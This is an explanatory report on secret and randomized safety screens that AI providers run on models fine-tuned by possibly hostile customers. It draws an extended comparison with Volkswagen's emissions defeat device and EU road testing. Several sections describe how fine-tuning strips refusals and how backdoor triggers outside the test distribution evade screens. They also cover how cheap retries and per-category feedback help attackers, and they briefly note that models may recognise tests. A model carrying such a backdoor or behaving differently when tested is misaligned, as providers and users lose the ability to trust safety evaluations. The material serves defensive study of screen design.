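# Secret and Randomized Safety Tests for Models Fine-Tuned by Hostile Customers

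## Why providers test customer models, and how a hostile customer can respond

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a small set of examples, so that it takes on a new style, format or body of knowledge. Several companies sell this as a service for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on its own machines. The customer can then send requests to the new model but never holds its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Before the model is first used, some companies test it for safety and block it if it gives too many harmful answers. A customer who wants those answers has reason to prepare for the test. In response, the company can hide its questions, vary them or write new ones.

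We call the company the provider, one training run a fine-tuning job, the test the screen, and whatever the customer is told afterwards the verdict. A hostile customer is one who wants behavior that the provider forbids. Most customers are not hostile.

### What the customer buys

Microsoft (2026) published a worked example of an ordinary fine-tuning job, in which a developer trains OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to summarize medical research. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, developers build a file of prompts with the desired answers, upload it, start the job and evaluate the result. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. On its serverless service, Microsoft reserves the tuned model for the customer who ordered it but does not let the customer download it.

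OpenAI opened self-service fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later counted thousands of organizations using the service and hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as other companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced it. OpenAI is now phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

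### How a model loses its refusals

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how further training by a customer affects those refusals. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade. A customer with no bad intentions could fine-tune a model on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through it raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, from 0.3% to 16.1%.

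Researchers have not settled how large the accidental damage usually is. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models that complied with almost no harmful requests on 100 harmless examples. Compliance rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively modest damage from ordinary harmless data, but also showed that data can be designed to do far more damage without containing harmful content. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics alone removed a substantial part of two open models' safety, though less than harmful data did. Training settings probably explain some of the variation, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches increased the damage. On OpenAI's service, they could set only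 the number of passes through the data. Researchers choose every setting when they train open models, so those results are only a rough guide to what happens on a hosted service.

Guo and colleagues also propose a reason that refusals are lost first. They argue that a model learns about harmful subjects in its original training, and that safety training mostly adds a link from that knowledge to a refusal. This link depends on a few directions in the last layers, where small changes to the weights can break it. They compared a model's internal activity before and after harmless tuning and found that the signal for refusal was still present but outweighed by the signal for compliance. When they copied internal activity between the two versions, they found that the late layers controlled which signal prevailed. A few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks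 Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take spoken input, where tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact.

Chance also affects test scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one run complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Scores also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly, generally more for fine-tuned models than for untuned ones. So when a model is near the pass mark, chance can fail an honest customer or pass a hostile one.

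Providers need to test the finished model because inspecting the training data can miss attacks. Qi and colleagues tried three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful examples, and none flagged more than 27% of the answers. OpenAI's own filter for training data, as it stood in 2023, flagged none of the examples. Better filters would catch more, but no filter for harmful content can catch a dataset that has none, and such datasets can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues proposed testing models automatically after fine-tuning and not releasing those that fail. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs checks on all fine-tuned models.

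### The order of moves

The provider first chooses an evaluation distribution (the probability distribution that test prompts are drawn from), the number of prompts, and the share of bad answers it will tolerate. The customer then chooses training data based on what the provider has published or the customer can guess. The provider trains the model, runs the screen and announces whether the model passed. If it failed, the customer may change the data and resubmit, or resubmit the same data in the hope of passing by chance. If it passed, the provider puts the model into service, and the customer writes the prompts from then on.

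That last move gives the customer a large advantage, because a hostile customer needs harmful answers only to prompts of its own choosing. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), separates two kinds of damage on this basis. The first is safety drift, in which the model refuses less across a broad range of inputs. Drift shows up on ordinary test prompts, and all the accidental damage above is drift. The second is a backdoor, which is behavior the model shows only when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger, so its answers to ordinary prompts still look normal.

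The provider holds most of the material evidence but doesn't know the customer's purpose. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) give their defender the training data and the model before and after tuning. The customer knows the purpose and any trigger, but never sees the weights, and sees the test prompts only if they leak or the provider publishes them.

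The provider also wants to keep its honest customers, so it cares about both the detection rate (the share of harmful models it flags) and the false positive rate (the share of honest models it flags by mistake). At a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 honest jobs. Egler and colleagues tested an automated auditor against eight kinds of attack, giving it only the 330 prompts from Qi and colleagues. It flagged 19.4% of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is rough because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits of honest models, but a fixed public list alone clearly misses most of these attacks.

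Honest customers notice when a safety test gives inconsistent results. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had passed earlier was now failing with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update and that the customer could retry rejected jobs after a day or two. Any provider that varies its prompts from job to job should expect more such complaints, and those from customers with borderline models will have some merit.

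### What an attack costs

No screen makes an attack impossible, so providers should judge a screen by how much it raises the attack cost, which is what a hostile customer must spend or risk to get a forbidden model through. The attack cost consists of fine-tuning jobs, money, accounts, the chance of a ban, and any usefulness the model loses.

Cost hardly deters a hostile customer. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. A failed attempt can cost even less, because Microsoft does not charge for a training run whose model fails the safety screen, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

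Needing many fine-tuning jobs hinders a hostile customer only if something limits how many they can run. Suppose a harmful model has a 10% chance of passing the safety tests on each attempt, because of random variation in training and testing. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give the customer a 65% chance of at least one pass. A provider that reviews each job in isolation won't notice that the same customer keeps failing. Counting failures by account makes each further attempt riskier for the customer.

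OpenAI warns that a whole organization can lose access after repeated policy violations. This threat is weaker when new accounts are easy to get, because a banned customer who can register again in five minutes loses only that time. OpenAI tells its own business customers to prevent users they have blocked from opening new accounts.

Lost usefulness is harder to judge. Qi and colleagues report that their tuned models kept their general abilities and even did slightly better on some tasks. In the one case they measured, concealment reduced the rate of harmful answers. A model trained to misbehave only on a trigger gave harmful answers to 63.3% of triggered prompts and 4.2% of plain ones, while a model trained without concealment did so 91.8% of the time. A hostile customer may well accept that loss. The 4.2% should worry a provider more, because the model tuned on harmless Alpaca data scored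 31.8% on the same 330 requests. The two runs used different standing instructions, so the comparison is loose, but a pass mark lenient enough for the Alpaca model would also have passed the backdoored model by a wide margin.

### Secrecy, randomization and held-out prompts

Secrecy means the customer does not know the prompts. Randomization means the prompts differ from job to job. Held-out generation means someone writes new prompts that no customer can have seen. A provider can use any of these without the others, though people often speak of them as one precaution.

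Take a provider with a confidential list of 330 prompts that it uses for every job. It has secrecy and nothing else, and a single leak spoils the screen for all later customers. Another provider might publish a pool of 100,000 prompts and draw 330 at random for each job. Now the customer knows every question that could come up and has to prepare for all of them. That sounds expensive, but it may not be: a model that refuses harmful requests in general will refuse the whole pool, whether or not it also has a backdoor. A third might write fresh prompts for each job and publish them afterwards. Nobody can rehearse the wording. If the writer always works from the same recipe, though, the customer can still predict what sort of prompt will come, and a backdoor needs no more than that to stay out of sight. (Airport security and platform auditors also vary the kind of check they make, which is randomization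 at a higher level.)

Security engineers have long objected to secret tests. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. A test that works only while its design is secret fails this standard. Designs leak, staff change jobs, and an opponent can often work out how a system operates from its results.

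Drawing secret prompts from a known design meets this objection. The provider can publish the harm categories, the method of writing prompts, the number of prompts and the pass mark, and keep secret only the prompts it will use for this job. Those prompts serve as a cryptographic key. They are easy to replace, and a leak compromises only one job. The confidential list of 330 is a poor key because it is the same for everyone and stays in use for years. A screen is even weaker if it relies on the customer not having thought of something, such as a language or format that the provider tests. The secret is then part of the design, and the protection ends once a customer thinks of it.

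### The chance of a hit

Suppose a customer's model has a backdoor. Write p for the trigger probability, the chance that one prompt from the evaluation distribution contains the trigger. One prompt misses with probability 1 − p. If the provider draws n prompts independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, this is about 3% for 330 prompts and about 63% for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 95% takes roughly 30,000 prompts.

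| Trigger probability p | 330 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A competent attacker aims for the last row, where the evaluation distribution never produces the trigger and the chance of a hit is zero for every n. Keeping the prompts secret or drawing new ones for each job does not change that. New prompts help only if the method for writing them has some chance of producing the trigger. When p is small, the provider needs a great many prompts to find the trigger, but the customer already knows it and can type it every time.

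The formula also overstates the provider's chance of detection, because including the trigger in a test prompt isn't enough. The model must misbehave on that prompt, the grader must notice, and the bad answer must change the verdict. OpenAI blocks a model when too many answers in a category fail, which is sensible because even untuned models fail some. GPT-3.5 Turbo initially gave 18 bad answers out of 330 (5.5%), so one more would look like noise.

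The same algebra bounds the failure rate when a model answers all 330 prompts safely. If its true failure rate on the evaluation distribution were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^330, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.9%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.9%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n trials without a failure. The bound is much weaker for individual kinds of harm, since 30 safe answers in one category only bound the failure rate there at about 10%. It also assumes that the prompts are drawn at random from the evaluation distribution. Rerunning a fixed list may expose some randomness in the model's answers, but it gives no information about prompts that aren't on the list.

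The bound holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from. A backdoored model with p = 0 can answer all 330 prompts safely, and its failure rate on that distribution is below 0.9%. Testing 10,000 clean prompts would tighten the bound to 0.03%, but the failure rate on inputs that contain the trigger could still be anything up to 100%.

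## The published safety checks of OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft both publish descriptions of their safety checks, including which harms they cover, what happens to a model that fails and what form the result takes. Neither company publishes the prompts or how many there are, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the test is to pass.

### OpenAI's screen

OpenAI first checks the training file. A customer whose file OpenAI had rejected posted the error message in a forum thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the message, the file either contained "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies or was an attempt to create outputs that violate them. The wording implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, but the message didn't include a limit.

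If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and tests it afterwards. A customer posted the log of one GPT-4.1 mini job in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained for 47 minutes, saved the new model and then began to evaluate it against the company's policies. By the time a model fails, OpenAI has already used the computing time to train it.

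According to OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, the test covers 13 categories. Nine of them have a definition that a customer can apply:

- hate, and hate with threats
- harassment with threats
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence
- instructions for self-harm, and expressions of intent to self-harm
- advice on committing illicit acts.

The other four are advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. OpenAI defines each only as content of that kind that violates its policies.

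OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and sends the customer a message listing the failed categories. The customer can also retrieve these results through the API. OpenAI suggests using them to decide which categories to target in retraining, and recommends the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, as a source of ideas for extra training data.

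A model has to pass in every category, so each added category raises the chance of a false alarm. If an honest customer's model has a 1% chance of failing each category, and the categories are independent, it will fail at least one of the 13 about 12% of the time. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, OpenAI would need thresholds that such a model fails less than once in 1,000 tests per category. Real categories overlap, which reduces the problem, but a provider that wants to keep honest customers still has a reason to set lenient thresholds, and those let more harmful models through.

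### Microsoft's screen

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and does its own safety screening. Its description of that screening, current in 2025, covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

Before training starts, Microsoft checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories responsible. The message can also include the number of problems found. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) quotes one that listed 70 under violence (RAI stands for responsible AI).

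After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and measures how often its answers contain the same four kinds of harm. The company says it tests its base models the same way. If the share of harmful answers is above what Microsoft calls an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories failed, asks them to review the data and resubmit, and does not charge for the training run.

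Microsoft's published rules do not let customers change the thresholds used to check training data, even if they have approval to modify the content filters on their deployed models. Ayala's organization had that approval, and she asked whether it could also modify the data check, because it was building a classifier and needed the rejected examples. The restriction makes work harder for people who build tools to detect violent content, but it also means that a hostile customer who persuades Microsoft to allow looser filters still faces the same check on its training data.

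Microsoft runs each evaluation in a workspace private to the customer. It stores no training data as part of the evaluation and logs only whether the model is deployable.

Some of these details may have changed since 2025, but the screen still exists. According to Microsoft's 2026 guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job partway can deploy the unfinished model only after safety evaluations are complete. The guide also covers newer models, including GPT-4.1 and, in private preview, GPT-5.

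### What the companies keep secret

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the training data | Yes | Yes, in 4 categories |
| Categories for the finished model | 13 | 4 |
| Pass thresholds | One per category, values not given | Fixed for all customers, values not given |
| Verdict on a failed model | Names the failed categories | Names the failed categories |
| Charge for a failed model | No rule in the guide | None |
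| Prompts, their number, how often they change | Not given | Not given |

The number of prompts matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a provider asks 30 questions in a category and fails any model that gives more than three bad answers. An honest customer's model that answers badly 5% of the time would fail about 6% of such tests, while a worse model that answers badly 15% of the time would pass about 32% of them. With 300 questions and a limit of 30 bad answers, the first model would almost never fail and the second would pass only about 1% of the time. Both tests fail a model if more than 10% of its answers are bad, so publishing that threshold would not reveal which test the provider was using.

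An error message hints at how often OpenAI changes its prompts. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a customer quoted a message about a fault in a test called refusals_v3 while it was running the hate category. The name could refer to a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI has revised at least twice, or to a method that writes new prompts for every job. It is similarly unclear whether Microsoft's simulated conversation uses the same prompts for every model. The prompts will differ if the simulator responds to the model's answers, but not if it follows a script.

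Microsoft is more open about its grader, the software that decides whether an answer is harmful. The screen uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics, and Microsoft also offers customers risk and safety evaluators that run on safety models it hosts, though the versions may differ. If they are similar, honest customers can use the evaluators to find problems before submitting a job, but hostile customers can also use them to estimate their scores without a failure on their record. Hostile customers would still have to guess the prompts, so the screen would depend more on keeping the prompts secret than it appears to.

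Public moderation tools seem to be poor predictors of whether training data will pass the companies' checks. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* ran OpenAI's public moderation tool on the rejected file at a very sensitive setting, and it flagged nothing. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes the same mismatch after Microsoft rejected a dataset for violence. If these accounts are right, the companies use other models or stricter settings for fine-tuning data, and a hostile customer cannot use the public tool to find out in advance whether a file will pass.

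### Which rules raise the attack cost

Naming the failed categories helps both honest and hostile customers. An honest customer whose customer-service model fails on self-harm can add examples of good answers on that subject and leave the rest of the data alone. A hostile customer learns where to be more careful. Knowing which of the 13 categories failed is also more informative than a bare "fail", and customers can gather more of this information with repeated submissions. A provider could tell customers only that the model failed, and explain the reason after a human had looked at the case. That would slow down hostile customers, but it would also delay honest ones, who are the large majority.

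Microsoft's rule of not charging for failed jobs keeps honest customers from paying for models they cannot use, but it also makes retries cheap for attackers. The worse model in the 30-question example would have about a 69% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, and Microsoft would charge only for the run that passed. Charging for failures after the first few would deter some retries. A cap on failed jobs per account would probably deter more, because small jobs cost little.

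Microsoft keeps only the final assessment, which protects the customer's data but limits what Microsoft can learn from repeated failures. It can count the failures by account, but it cannot see whether a customer's harmful-answer rate fell slightly with each submission until it was just under the threshold. That pattern would justify a closer look but would not prove bad intent, because honest customers who follow Microsoft's advice to fix their data produce it too. Microsoft could keep the scores for each category without keeping any training data.

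A single job can also produce several usable models. Both companies save a version after each pass through the data and keep the last three, and Microsoft lets customers copy these versions between subscriptions. The screen has to cover every version a customer can deploy. Microsoft explicitly requires safety evaluations for the version it saves when a customer pauses a job. In its guide, OpenAI promises to assess "the resulting model" but does not mention the earlier versions, which may or may not go through the same test.

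Customers can also fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. A provider that compared each model only with its predecessor could miss a gradual decline in safety over many rounds. Fixed thresholds avoid this weakness because every model has to meet the same standard.

These rules mostly affect customers who fail at least once. Egler and colleagues warn that a model with a backdoor can look benign under evaluation, so it may pass at the first attempt, and the customer would then not need a list of failed categories or a free retry. Less informative verdicts or more expensive retries would therefore do little against a well-made backdoor, though they would still help against cruder attacks.

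Once a model has passed the checks, a hostile customer's remaining risk is that the provider notices how the customer uses it. OpenAI says that for GPT-5 and later models, it sorts requests by risk and warns organizations that repeatedly send high-risk ones. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to GPT-5. The models in OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide belong to the older GPT-4.1 family, so this process may not apply to them.

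### What honest customers report

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the customer's dataset had passed and later failed. The customer was training a model to turn questions about data into step-by-step analysis plans, and nothing in that description suggests harmful content. The different results may be due to chance, since Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores vary from run to run. But the customer had kept the same seed, and Microsoft tells its own customers that the same seed and settings should give the same result except in rare cases.

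A fault in the screen is more likely. The reply in that thread, about an update and a wait of a day or two, appears almost word for word in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where customers reported that the test itself had crashed. One of them asked for release notes explaining the problem and the fix, but the person who had replied had no more information to share. The customer with the failed dataset could not tell whether the test was broken or stricter, and had already spent time retraining on the older dataset to find out.

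Customers have made similar complaints about the check on training data. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* wrote that OpenAI had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and rejected it for newer models. Another person in the thread objected to spending time and money on a dataset only to have it blocked a month later. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, customers complained that OpenAI no longer identified the offending lines, so they couldn't fix their files. One of them tried a public research dataset of short political statements from Twitter and got the same error.

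These are unverified reports from people who had a reason to complain, and they don't show how often honest customers' jobs fail. A hostile customer with a blocked file could post the same message, so OpenAI has a reason to keep its public answers short even when the customer is honest and OpenAI is at fault.

### Where customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI began phasing out fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, by excluding new organizations. On July 2, it also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

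OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026. A later edition of its schedule sets January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including the fine-tuned ones. By that date, eight days after the deadline for new fine-tuning jobs, OpenAI will have shut down every model in its supervised fine-tuning guide.

In an email to developers quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI explained that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure, but it has probably made attacks harder, because a customer whom OpenAI bans can no longer register a new organization and start again. Losing an account that still has access is therefore a heavier penalty for a hostile customer.

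Microsoft is keeping its fine-tuning service open longer than OpenAI. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until March 31, 2027. Other customers had until March 31, 2026 to qualify by starting to fine-tune one of the two. For the GPT-4.1 family, Microsoft will allow training until it retires the base model, and deployment for a year after that. As OpenAI withdraws from fine-tuning, Microsoft's screen will become the main safeguard for customized versions of OpenAI's models.

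Sawers also reports that Google still offers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models and that Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude, though he does not describe how either company tests the results. Customers can also fine-tune open models on their own machines, where no provider can check the finished model. Once passing a provider's screen costs more than training an open model to do the same harm, a hostile customer will use the open model. The screen then prevents only misuse that requires abilities open models lack.

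## Volkswagen's emissions software and the move to road tests

OpenAI and Microsoft keep their test prompts secret, but car regulators long published every detail of their emissions test. Starting with model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test.

On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice accusing Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' software turned on full emission controls only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases. Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice includes a long statement of facts that records the motive and the internal arguments.

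### A test that anyone could look up

In the laboratory, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The US city cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. The protocol also sets the room temperature and the condition of the car. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators standardize and publish all this so that an independent party can run the same test fairly, but manufacturers can read the same documents.

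Volkswagen had a commercial reason to cheat. In the 2006 project to bring diesel cars to the American market, supervisors realized that they could not design an engine that met the stricter NOx limits and also attracted enough buyers. The larger 3.0-liter engine cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution called AdBlue. Injecting less of it on the road made the cars pollute more, but allowed a smaller tank, a bigger trunk and longer intervals between services.

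### How the software told a test from a road

US law calls such a mechanism a defeat device, which it defines as one that weakens emission controls under conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use, with a few exceptions such as protecting the engine. Contag and colleagues divide it into two parts. One monitors the car for signs that it is not being tested, and the other changes the engine's settings when those signs appear.

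The monitoring can be crude. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors programmed Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, and regulators missed it because they tested with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

Volkswagen's software used several signals to detect emissions tests. At startup it checked fluid temperatures and air pressure. During the drive it compared the distance covered with the time elapsed, and matched the result against stored profiles of known test cycles. Later versions also checked the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn it when a car is tested on rollers. According to Contag and colleagues, Fiat's 500X used a simple timer, which works because laboratory tests are short.

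In the firmware that Contag and colleagues examined, the car ran in a low-emission test mode until something ruled out a test. Wrongly treating a road trip as a test slightly reduced performance, but missing a real test could have lost Volkswagen its certificate. In 2012, hardware began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that long periods in test mode were straining the exhaust system. As part of the fix, they added the steering check, which a supervisor approved in 2013. Volkswagen later installed it in older cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

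Contag and colleagues also searched for the stored profiles in firmware from repair-shop portals and hobbyists who tune engines. Of the 924 versions they could analyze, 406 contained a potential defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one profile switched on. Analyzing a version took less than two minutes on average. But their tool looked only for Volkswagen's method and would probably have missed Fiat's timer. The researchers also had technical documents that named the variables in the code, which made it much easier to know what to look for.

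### Three cars on the road

The discrepancy first came to light before anyone had read the firmware. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, had commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions on American roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387. The initial proposal, which included several options, was for about $193,662.

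For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove five routes in California: a highway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They checked the cars for fault codes beforehand and found none. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in the state regulator's laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

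| Car | NOx control | Laboratory result | Road result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Storage catalyst | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 |
| B | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 |
| C | Urea injection | Not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. The researchers started their road runs with warm engines, so the extra NOx that cold engines usually emit cannot explain the gap.

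The results depended heavily on the route. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State and averaged six times the limit. It was below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, however, so a road test only on flat highway might have passed it. Car C was clean everywhere except in the mountains, where it exceeded the limit tenfold. That result does not show whether the cause was cheating or an engine that performs badly on hills. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

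Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. The company then spent more than a year offering regulators repairs and explanations while hiding the software. Contag and colleagues argue that black-box testing makes such software nearly impossible to discover during a test. That is a fair claim about tests the software recognizes. The road measurements were also black-box, but they revealed a problem because the researchers drove the cars differently than in those tests. They did not reveal the cause.

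### Europe's road test

European regulators already knew that diesel cars were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) blames weak test procedures combined with weak enforcement. The Commission had set up a working group on road testing in January 2011, more than four years before the EPA's notice. The first rules, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), applied from January 2016 and at first only required manufacturers to measure and report.

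In the real driving emissions test, a driver takes the car onto public roads with portable instruments for 90 minutes to two hours, covering set shares of urban, rural and motorway driving. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so a manufacturer cannot program the car to recognise the test from one stored speed profile. The rules are public, and the variation does not depend on secrecy.

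The rules limit what counts as a valid trip. *Real Driving Emissions*, from AECC, an industry association for emission controls, lists "moderate" conditions of 0 to 30°C and altitudes up to 700 meters. "Extended" conditions, where the test is more lenient, run from −7 to 35°C and to higher altitudes. In its 2019 program, the UK government's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit* treated anything below 3°C as extended and divided the emissions result by 1.6. The rules also limit how hard the driver may accelerate and how much the car may climb.

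A car passes the road test if its NOx emissions stay below the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor, both for the whole trip and for the urban part. ICCT (2016) gives the laboratory limit for diesel cars as 80 milligrams per kilometer. DieselNet's technical reference page *EU* lists the conformity factors.

| Stage | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
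| Euro 6d, from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, adopted in August 2022 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

Under the first factor, a car tested in extended conditions could emit about 269 mg/km, more than three times the laboratory limit, and still pass. Part of the allowance covers the portable instruments, which are less accurate than a laboratory's. That explains only a little of the original 2.1, since the JRC estimated the necessary margin for NOx at 32% in 2020 and 23% in 2021. Most of the rest gave manufacturers time to adapt. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calls relaxing environmental limits in this way a dangerous precedent. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had lacked the authority to introduce the factors by itself, but did not rule on whether they were technically necessary.

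The Commission acknowledged in its first regulation that a single road test before approval cannot cover every kind of traffic and weather. It therefore emphasized testing cars already in service. Those checks now apply for five years or 100,000 km. Manufacturers must also enable independent parties to test their cars on public roads, for example by supplying exhaust adapters and access to engine data. A manufacturer whose software performs well on the approval trip may still face later tests on trips that others plan.

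### Whether emissions fell

Before the road test, diesel cars' emissions were high enough to leave room for a large improvement. ICCT reviewed 1,400 tests that government authorities had run under controlled conditions on diesel cars built before the change. It set its own threshold for "suspicious" NOx emissions, meaning emissions that suggested a prohibited defeat device. Emissions exceeded this threshold in 85% of the tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of those on early Euro 6 cars. ICCT based the threshold on expected engine behavior and tests of other vehicles, so exceeding it does not prove that a car had a defeat device.

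DieselNet credits the road test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust NOx controls and with greatly increasing compliance "under most operating conditions", but does not quantify the improvement. The tightening of the factor from 2.1 to 1.10 is consistent with that judgment but is weaker evidence, because a stricter rule doesn't show that cars emit less.

The qualification about operating conditions is important. TNO (2019), a Dutch research institute, listed situations outside the road test in which NOx might be high:

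- acceleration harder than the rules allow
- motorway speeds above 145 km/h
- motorway congestion
- towing a trailer or caravan
- air conditioning in temperatures above 30°C.

Driving in traffic jams and towing a caravan are ordinary uses of a car. Some of these emissions have innocent technical causes. In cold weather, for example, a manufacturer may recirculate less exhaust gas to prevent condensation in the engine. But TNO also suspected that manufacturers had sometimes tuned their controls to comply with the road test instead of keeping emissions low everywhere. If so, they were still designing for a test, although the new one covered a much wider range of conditions.

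Regulators can test cars outside the conditions covered by the legal test without rewriting it. *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019) describes a campaign of this kind on 21 cars, including tests below −7°C, above 1,300 meters and with hard driving. ICCT has also published a seven-step method for detecting improper changes in emission controls through vehicle tests alone. According to its *VW defeat devices* page, ICCT tried the method on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

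### What carries over to customer models

A provider can copy the road test by drawing prompts from a wide range of realistic requests, since a fixed list of prompts resembles a fixed driving cycle. A screen confined to short exchanges in a few languages has a boundary like the one at −7°C, and the provider should occasionally test outside it. As graders become more accurate, the provider can also tighten a pass mark it first set leniently to protect honest customers, just as regulators lowered the conformity factors.

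Testing near a boundary is less informative for models, however. An engineer can list conditions that strain an engine, such as cold, altitude or a heavy load, and a car that is dirty at −8°C may already show signs of it at −6°C. A backdoor's trigger can be arbitrary, and the model may behave normally on inputs that closely resemble it. (Whether models can also recognize tests as such is a separate problem.)

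Car regulators also had outside help that a provider lacks. Researchers at West Virginia University could obtain a Volkswagen and drive it wherever they liked, but only the provider and the customer can query a private fine-tuned model. The provider has the model's weights, as Contag and colleagues had the firmware. But programmers wrote that firmware and documented its variables, and no such documentation exists for a model's weights.

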